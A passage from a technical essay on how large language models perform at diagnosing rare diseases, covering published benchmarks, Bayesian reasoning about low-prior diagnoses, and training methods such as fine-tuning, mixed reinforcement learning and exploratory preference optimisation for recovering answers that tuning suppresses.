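Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) reported one of the largest peer-reviewed tests in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. They gave seven models 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. All seven did worse than Exomiser, a program common in genetics laboratories that matches a patient's findings against stored disease profiles. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, got much higher scores from four models on 152 cases. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues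 (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, used the records of 145 hospital patients, with an average of 128 findings each. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested a model on the hardest cases, 515 from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whose illnesses ordinary investigation has failed to identify.

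| Test | System | Right disease first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | o1-preview (best model) | 23.6% | – | 36.8% |
| Reese and colleagues | Exomiser | 35.5% | – | 58.5% |
| Ao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best model) | 64.5% | 78.9% | – |
| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B (best model) | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.3 | 16.7% | 25.6% | – |

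The choice of cases matters a great deal. Several of these models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

When the correct disease appears in a model's list but not at the top, the model can produce the diagnosis but has ranked it too low. This explains only a minority of the misses. Of the diagnoses that o1-preview failed to put first, 17% were elsewhere in its top ten. The share elsewhere in the top five was 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11% for GPT-5.3. Reranking the same lists could not recover the rest.

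A rare answer is also more likely to appear in a list than in repeated samples, because each entry in a list must differ from the ones before it. In the headache example, a list of four diagnoses would always include the tumour, while ten separate replies from the reference model would have only an 18% chance of including it. A good top-ten score therefore shows what a doctor could get by asking for ten possibilities, but not what a patient would hear in a single reply.

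Comparisons with physicians depend on which physicians take part. In the test by Ao and colleagues, physicians were right in 26.3% of cases. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases for *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, published in *Nature* in 2026. On 163 hospital cases, these physicians put the right disease first 54.6% of the time and in their top five 65.6% of the time. DeepRare, a system that combines a language model with medical databases, scored 64.4% and 78.5%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI. They saw only a standardised list of findings and could not question or examine the patients, which probably handicaps a doctor more than a program. They could also list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, which may have lowered their top-five score.

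When they listed the right disease at all, the physicians put it first 83% of the time and DeepRare 82%. The review *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* describes a study of oral diseases in which the difference was larger. The figures there work out to 95% for specialists and 77% for ChatGPT-4.

### How accuracy changes with rarity

An average over all rare diseases can hide the results for the rarest ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups 2,000 patients by how common their disease is. A "less-rare" disease affects at least one person in 100,000, and an "ultra-rare" one affects fewer. The table gives the share of patients for whom the right disease was ranked first.

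| System | Less-rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The study's baseline group included eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. All eight scored 4.6% or less on ultra-rare diseases, and four of them left the right disease out of their top five diagnoses in more than 95% of these cases. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy was 18.2% on diseases that affect one to nine people in a million and 0.4% on diseases that affect fewer than one in a million.

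Much of the contrast comes from a few famous diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of the less-rare cases in the collection the sample came from. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models were still two to six times as accurate on the less-rare group as on the rarer one, compared with nine to 25 times before the weighting. The matching program's 25.6% is also uncertain, because the same researchers often compiled both the patient records and the disease profiles. Under a stricter control for this overlap, the program's score fell to 5.2%.

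It's not settled whether a disease's rarity itself lowers a model's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy on RareArena, a benchmark built from published case reports, did not fall as diseases became rarer and was instead linked to how often the medical literature mentions a disease. That explanation is plausible because models learn from text. A very rare disease with a large literature may be easier for a model to diagnose than a more common one that few people write about.

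### Systems that look things up

If a model's training data contained too little about a disease, the model can look it up. DeepRare searches the literature, databases and earlier cases, proposes diagnoses, then searches again for evidence for and against each one. Across seven public sets of cases, it ranked the right disease first 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 33.4% for the best language model on its own. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, adding DeepRare's search and checking steps raised accuracy on five public datasets from 26.1% to 54.7%.

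To find out which kind of help matters, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with increasing amounts of support. Their system, liteOdyssey, gives an ordinary model a written diagnostic procedure, which clinicians revised over 42 rounds using the model's mistakes on 50 cases.

| Support | 370 published cases (LIRICAL) | 150 cases of poorly indexed diseases | 573 further cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
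| Better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Prompt and medical databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full procedure and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

A better prompt hardly helped, so poor wording alone did not explain the missing diagnoses. Access to the databases helped a lot, and adding the procedure helped further, although specialised tools were added at the same time. The gains were as large for diseases that were not used to develop the procedure. One of the procedure's final steps compares the leading diagnosis with rarer ones that better fit the patient's specific features, so the model has to consider answers that models tend to omit.

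The improvement was much smaller for patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, even after the clinicians had adapted the procedure to 50 of them. The right disease came first in 20.4% of cases instead of 16.7%, and appeared in the top five in 31.8% instead of 25.6%. Published cases tend to be more typical than these patients. A system that searches the literature might also find the report a published test case came from, so results from private hospital records are more convincing. DeepRare put the right disease first in 58% of 975 such cases from a Shanghai hospital, which it processed without sending data outside.

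### When a low rank is correct

A model that ranks a rare disease low may be right to do so. Consider a 22-year-old with a tremor and mildly abnormal liver tests. One possible cause is Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. It is treatable, but it can be fatal without treatment. Suppose that one person in 30,000 has it, that 30% of them show this combination of findings, and that one in 1,000 other people does too. (These figures are illustrative.) Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the findings by how much likelier the findings are with the disease than without it:

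$$\frac{P(\text{Wilson}\mid\text{findings})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{findings})}=\frac{1}{29{,}999}\times\frac{0.3}{0.001}\approx 0.01$$

The findings raise the probability of Wilson's disease 300-fold, but only to about 1%. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, should therefore rank several common explanations above it.

It should still mention the disease. If a test costs C and an early diagnosis is worth B to a patient who has the disease, testing is worthwhile when

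$$p\,B>C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose a blood test detects every case, and the benefit of detecting one is 2,000 times the cost of the test. The threshold for testing is then 0.05%, and this patient's 1% probability is 20 times that. Testing 1,000 such patients would cost 1,000 units and give the ten who have the disease a total of about 20,000 units of benefit. If the benefit were only 50 times the cost, the threshold would be 2% and the doctor should not order the test yet. A disease's rank depends on its probability, but the decision to list it also depends on the harm of missing it.

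The correct ranking of diagnoses depends on the setting. In a clinic where one patient in 300 has Wilson's disease, the same findings would raise its probability to about 50%. Every patient in a rare-disease benchmark has a rare disease, so a model that reasons correctly about the general population can score badly. Some researchers, including Eiz AlDin and colleagues, reduce this problem by asking the model only for rare diseases. But rare diseases also differ in frequency. The collection that Jiang and colleagues sampled contains four times as many ultra-rare cases as less-rare ones, so a model with accurate population figures would wrongly favour the less-rare diseases.

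Tests of a single final diagnosis also don't measure the skill this patient needs. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School found that leading models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider beforehand.

### Four causes of a miss

A model may leave out a rare disease because it never learned about the disease, because the disease really is unlikely, because tuning has suppressed the answer, or because the case lacks the necessary information. Any of these causes can produce the same wrong answer, but a researcher can test for each.

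| Cause | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | Name the disease and ask for its main features | The model can't give them |
| Correct low prior | Say that the patient attends a clinic where the disease is common | The disease moves up by the amount Bayes' rule predicts |
| Suppression by tuning | Give the case to the model saved before tuning | The earlier model names the disease more often |
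| Missing information | Add the relevant test results | The disease moves to the top |

*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models' knowledge directly by asking them for the typical features and responsible genes of rare diseases. In the liteOdyssey results, accuracy on poorly indexed diseases rose from 4.7% to 30.7% with access to databases, which also suggests that knowledge is often lacking. This isn't proof, because a database can also prompt a model to suggest a disease that it has learned about but rarely names.

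The evidence that cases lack information is stronger. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that merges several models' suggestions into one list. In tests on 8,567 cases, the right disease was in the top five for 79.6% of cases at the first visit and 96.1% after follow-up results. For DeepRare, adding genetic data to the symptoms raised first-answer accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1% at one hospital and from 33.3% to 63.6% at another. Sometimes the information exists but nobody has interpreted it. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital used a model to re-examine old genetic data and found diagnoses for 18 patients, which experts then confirmed.

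Case descriptions can also contain too much, including the diagnosis itself. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested the CaBot system on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases, but in only 30.8% of 26 cases whose referral letters did not mention the diagnosis.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that most misses in their hospital data came from poor ranking rather than from missing information, because patients usually had at least one finding typical of their disease. With 128 findings per patient, one match is weak evidence. In their own comparison, the models tended to miss patients who had fewer of the typical features.

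Zhao and colleagues had specialists review 200 cases in which DeepRare left the right disease out of its top five. In 38.5% of them, the system chose a disease too similar to the right one to tell apart by symptoms, so the problem was missing information. In 41%, it gave too much weight to some findings and too little to others, a reasoning error that none of the four causes describes well. Only 2.5% were plain factual errors, but DeepRare can look facts up, so a model working alone might make more.

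### Whether tuning suppresses rare diagnoses

The available before-and-after comparisons concern medical tuning, which trains a general model further on medical material. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama, ranked the correct disease first in 3.6% of ultra-rare cases, compared with 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the hospital data, the figures were 9.5% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. However, OpenBioLLM was built on Llama 3, which is older than both general models, so Meta's later improvements may explain some of the difference. The three medical models that Reese and colleagues tested also did worse than the four general ones, but those models differ in size and training too.

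*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on familiar cases but often reduced it on unfamiliar ones, including rare diseases. Reinforcement learning with access to a search system transferred better to unfamiliar cases. This shows that tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at diagnosing rare diseases, although rater preferences did not cause the decline here.

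The student-doctor theory and the headache calculation explain how proxy feedback could suppress a rare diagnosis, but none of these evaluations isolated its effect or measured whether it does.

Suppression could happen even if the checker has every patient's true diagnosis. Suppose a calibrated model gives Wilson's disease a probability of 0.01 and three common explanations 0.40, 0.30 and 0.29. The checker awards one point if the single diagnosis in the reply is correct, so naming Wilson's disease earns 0.01 points on average and naming the most common explanation earns 0.40. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would name Wilson's disease about once in 3,000 replies instead of once in 100. Accepting the right disease anywhere in a list would remove this pressure, but adding Wilson's disease to the list would gain only 0.01 points on average, because the score doesn't depend on how harmful a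 miss would be.

To measure the effect of proxy feedback, researchers could make two copies of a fine-tuned model and train both on the same prompts and pairs of replies, with the same β and number of steps. Medical students would judge the pairs for one copy, and specialists in rare diseases would judge them for the other. Some of the replies would have to name rare diseases so that the two groups had something to disagree about. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

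The test patients should include people with common diseases in realistic proportions, so that a model can't score better by naming rare diseases indiscriminately. For each patient, the researchers would sample many ordinary replies from the starting model and both copies, then ask each for a list of ten diagnoses, and finally ask about the missed disease by name. If the students' copy names rare diseases less often than the starting model and the specialists' copy does not, the students' judgements are responsible. If the students' copy can still list and describe those diseases when asked, training has made it less likely to mention them but hasn't erased its knowledge of them.

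Such a test needs about 2,300 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% on a single prompt, at the usual 5% significance level. Generating the replies takes little compute, but specialists would need a lot of time to judge thousands of pairs, including enough that mention rare diseases.

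## Supplying the missing answers from expert data

If a model never mentions a tumour, neurologists can write full replies for it to imitate, solve hard cases for reinforcement learning to build on, judge the model's own replies, or judge unusual replies that an algorithm searches for. The later options take less work from the neurologists but require the model to produce more of the missing answer itself.

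### Imitating answers that experts wrote

Supervised fine-tuning can introduce an answer that the model would never sample, because the expert supplies it. It also pushes hardest on the expert tokens that have the lowest probability under the model, because the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that probability.

The expert data must contain the missing answer. If neurologists name a diagnosis once in a thousand replies, it takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of including it. More replies won't help if the developer asks only for the most likely diagnosis. A neurologist who thinks a tension headache is most likely, but a tumour 20% likely, will write "tension headache" every time, and a model trained on a million such replies would still not learn to suggest a tumour. Developers can avoid this by asking for several possibilities with rough probabilities.

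Fine-tuning removed most of the diversity from one Olmo 3 lineage, so one might suspect that it always narrows a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

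A model with R above 1 repeats itself more than the target population does, and one with R below 1 is too varied. In the headache example, C is 0.315 for the expert and 0.457 for the reference model, so R is 1.45. A model that named all four diagnoses equally often would have an R of 0.79.

To see why fine-tuning can err in either direction, let p be the target distribution and b the model's average error across repeated training runs. Then

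$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance across runs}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

The first two terms in the numerator are never negative, so they push towards repetition. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the others.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question. Three of the models started with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but small amounts of training data made it worse, and its R reached 2.22 on one survey before recovering. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

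In a programming test before fine-tuning, both Qwen models were too diverse, writing programs that differed more in structure than accepted human solutions did, while both Gemma models wrote programs that were too similar. The median R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four medians towards 1.

These results are good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently cause narrowing, but a model can match the human level of diversity without covering the human answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability is at most the square root of the forward KL from the target to the model. However, a small difference in collision probability doesn't guarantee a small forward KL. A model that named the three other headache diagnoses equally often and never mentioned a tumour would have an R of 1.06, but its forward KL would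 be infinite.

Imitation can also go wrong when expert answers look very different from the model's own. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found this with human-written solutions to mathematics problems. Training for many passes over the solutions made the model memorise them, which left little variety for later reinforcement learning to use. Stopping the training early produced a model that could not write reliably in either its own style or the humans'.

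### Putting expert solutions into reinforcement learning

With ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds one correct solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to seven of the model's own attempts. The method, LUFFY, calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group average. If all seven attempts fail, the added solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the added solution.

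Simple mixing has a weakness, however. It scales the push on each expert token by the model's own probability for that token, so the model mostly reinforces what it already tended to write. LUFFY reshapes this weight to favour unlikely tokens. From the paper's formulas, we can calculate the size of the push when the advantage is 1:

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Supervised fine-tuning | Simple mixing | LUFFY |
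|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

LUFFY helps when an answer is rare because several of its tokens are each fairly unlikely. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.03 each make an answer rarer than one in a million. But when a single token is about that rare, supervised fine-tuning reinforces it 100,000 times as strongly as LUFFY does.

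On a set of hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but kept rising with LUFFY. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also trains on outside solutions and gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. As the number of attempts grew, its pass@k curves stayed above those of the base model and GRPO, while GRPO's curves converged with the base model's or fell below them. On two easier benchmarks, RL-PLUS came close to the maximum score.

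POPE uses expert solutions only as hints. Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, then looked for the shortest opening of a human solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, and it learned only from the text it wrote itself. Given 16 attempts, the trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems. On recent competition mathematics, it scored 58% in one attempt and 83% in 16, up from 48% and 77% before training.

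Practising with hints also helped the model solve problems without them, apparently because it often went back over the hint's reasoning. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or paraphrase the hint, it solved more problems with hints and fewer without. They also tried training without expert solutions by rewarding randomness in token choices, optimising pass@k directly or mixing in easier problems. None of these methods made more of the hard problems solvable. Optimising pass@k can't help when the chance of success on each attempt is practically zero.

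*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first gives the model all of the expert's reasoning as a hint, then gradually shortens the hint to a tenth of that reasoning. When the model fails to complete a solution correctly, *MOER* substitutes the full expert solution. Training collapsed without this step. Other methods do not need a stronger model. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) adds partial solutions to 20% of prompts, using a weak model for guidance, and *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) puts worked examples from existing datasets into the prompt.

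Most of these papers report that their mixed methods reach higher accuracy than imitating expert solutions first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the apparent advantage to software errors. The worst error let only the first of several small batches in each update reach the optimiser, which weakened the imitation stage. The mixed methods ran on different software, so this error did not affect them. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

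| Training | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5% | Yan and colleagues |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (with the errors) | 48.2% | Yan and colleagues |
| MOER | 49.1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | Yan and colleagues |
| RL-PLUS | 53.4% | Dong and colleagues |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (corrected) | 57.0% | Limozin and colleagues |

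*RL-PLUS* and *MOER* both use the uncorrected 48.2% as a baseline, so their claims to beat the two-stage method are unreliable. With Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining, the corrected two-stage method scored 43.7% and the best published mixed method scored 21.5%. With Qwen, one mixed method, SRFT, still scored higher than the corrected two-stage method on science and general knowledge, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

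These scores measure accuracy, not coverage, so they can't refute the pass@k results from RL-PLUS and POPE. But they suggest that a developer with thousands of good expert solutions should try imitation first. The curriculum method described earlier also began each round with imitation. Imitation may work better here because it gives much more weight to tokens the model rarely writes, as calculated above. With only a few solutions, or solutions in an unfamiliar style, hints may work better.

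All these experiments used problems with a checkable answer. For the patient with headaches, the checker would have to accept the tumour diagnosis. Otherwise, training would make both the expert's reply and the model's own attempts to reach it less likely.

### Expert comparisons and rubrics

Judging a reply takes an expert less time than writing one. Expert comparisons can train a new reward model or, if the inclusion condition holds, the small adapter described earlier. They make some of the model's existing answers more likely, so the developer must make sure the pairs include the missing answer. One way is to have a model write several deliberately different candidates at once.

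Comparisons also provide little information about how often the model should give an answer. Suppose neurologists prefer the tumour reply to each alternative 70% of the time because it mentions a danger the others omit. The reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then name a tumour in 99% of replies, far above the expert's 20%. Amplification can make the model alarmist as easily as it can remove a minority answer.

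A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good reply, each worth some points. An expert writes it once, and a language model then uses it to score any number of replies. For the headache prompt, a rubric could give a fifth of the points for naming a dangerous cause and explaining which symptom would suggest it. A reply could earn these points and still put tension headache first, so the rubric would not force a choice between the two diagnoses.

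At β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 points multiplies a reply's odds by 7.4. If the reference model mentions a dangerous cause in 2% of replies, the optimum mentions it in about 13%. If the reference model mentions it once in a million replies, the optimum still mentions it fewer than eight times in a million. A rubric can therefore make a rare answer more common, but it can't add one that the reference model never gives. It also gives no points for anything the expert didn't think to include.

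### Rewarding the model for trying unlikely answers

An algorithm can also search for the missing answer and ask the expert only to judge what it finds. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, do this with a small change to online DPO, which they call XPO. In each round i, the current model writes one reply and the reference model writes another, ỹ_i. A rater picks the better reply, y_w, over the worse one, y_l. The next policy minimises

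$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first, weighted by α, falls when the policy gives less probability to the reference model's replies, so probability moves towards replies that the reference model seldom writes. This treats unjudged replies optimistically. Either they turn out to be good, or the rater rejects them and the policy learns not to repeat them.

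Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without this bonus can fail even when there are only two possible answers. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a case in which it has a substantial chance of staying at least an eighth of a point below the best score for ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds. That is six rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. It fails because the reference model almost never writes the better answer.

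XPO's guarantee depends instead on a quantity called *coverability*. For a single prompt and a set Π of candidate policies, it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here μ can be any distribution, not just the reference model's. If we treat each headache diagnosis as one answer and take μ to be uniform, no policy can give any diagnosis more than 4 times the probability μ gives it. Coverability is therefore at most 4, even if the reference model names a tumour once in a million replies, which would make the global coverage constant a million.

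After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max bounds β times the log-ratio between any candidate policy and the reference model. The result assumes that Π contains the optimal policy and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bound no longer depends exponentially on 1/β, but it still grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

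For whole replies, coverability could be as large as the number of possible replies, unless the candidate policies are closely related. The objective also becomes harder to optimise as β shrinks. The bonus doesn't distinguish a neglected diagnosis from nonsense, so an expert might have to reject many bad replies before seeing a good one.

In a small experiment, Llama-3-8B scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of training with XPO, and 27.3% after the same training without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change such scores by three or four points. The experiment did not test whether rare correct answers became more common.

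### When a reference model learned from too few experts

A developer who has some expert examples might fine-tune the reference model on them and let the KL penalty keep later training close to the experts. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show how this can backfire. They worked with simulated robots, whose reference policy predicted the expert's action in each situation as a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. For a trained policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

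$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

The reference policy should be uncertain, with a large σ₀, in situations unlike any demonstration. But training rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations, and its σ₀ shrank towards zero elsewhere. If the robot tries an action 0.5 away from the reference policy's prediction, with σ = 0.1, the penalty is 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and about 1,300 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The robot is then penalized heavily for departing from a bad guess. The gradients also explode, and learning slows or stops.

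A *Gaussian process* solved the problem, while setting a minimum variance and averaging several networks did not. This statistical model keeps the demonstrations themselves and becomes less certain as a situation gets further from them, so the penalty is strong near the expert's examples and weak elsewhere. In a task where a robot hand had to open a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same predicted actions and varied only the uncertainty. The robot succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process, but at most 20% of the time with the neural networks' uncertainty estimates.

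A language model could have a milder form of this problem. If fine-tuning on a few hundred expert replies made the reference model overconfident about other patients, it might give a correct diagnosis almost no probability. Raising that probability to 0.20 adds a KL of 2.3 nats if it starts at one in a million and 5.0 nats if it starts at one in a trillion. The penalty grows logarithmically as the starting probability shrinks, far more slowly than for the robot, but it could still exceed the available reward.

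A Gaussian process can't generate text such as medical advice, but a developer could get some of the same protection by using an equal mixture of the expert-tuned model and the broader model it came from as the reference. The mixture would give every reply at least half the probability that the broader model gives it, so the KL penalty could exceed the penalty under the broader model alone by at most β ln 2. This is an extrapolation from robot control and would need testing.

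### Finding a gap before deployment

Any test for gaps needs expert answers that were not in the model's training data. Experts should write them before seeing the model's replies, because experts who only choose among those replies may never mention what is missing from them.

The easiest test is to compute the probability the model assigns to each expert answer. An average over many answers can hide a failure on a rare diagnosis, so it helps to look at the worst cases separately. Any model gives a long reply a tiny probability, which makes a single score hard to interpret. A developer could instead take a neurologist's reply that names a tumour, make a copy that names tension headache, and score both before and after preference tuning. If tuning lowers the log-probability of the tumour version by 10 nats relative to the copy, the odds of the tumour version against the copy have fallen by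 a factor of about 22,000.

That comparison covers only one wording, so the developer should also sample replies and count how many name each diagnosis. If none of 300 replies names a tumour, the model's rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, which is too low if neurologists name one 20% of the time. The developer must report the number of samples with the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited attempts, but an ordinary softmax model could then solve practically every problem with a short answer. Even the 128 failures that Qu and colleagues required are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%. They also allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, because cutting replies short can make a problem look harder than it is.

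When these tests reveal a gap, or when too few expert answers exist to run them, the system should refer similar cases to a human. The model's own confidence identifies these cases poorly. A model that can no longer produce the tumour answer will output "tension headache" in sample after sample, which looks like certainty, and the robot experiments show that averaging several networks doesn't reliably reveal overconfidence either. Better signals come from outside the model, such as a symptom that neurologists have listed as a warning sign, a database result that includes a disease the model left out, or a close match with a test case that the model failed.

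Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients with headaches have a warning sign, pain that follows lying down. If a rule catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a neurologist has to see 288 patients instead of 10,000. The developer can then add the neurologist's replies to the next round of fine-tuning, which gives the model expert answers to the prompts where it most needs them. Ten patients with the warning sign would still get only the model's reply, so the developer should also send the neurologist a random sample of unflagged cases to find out what the rule misses.
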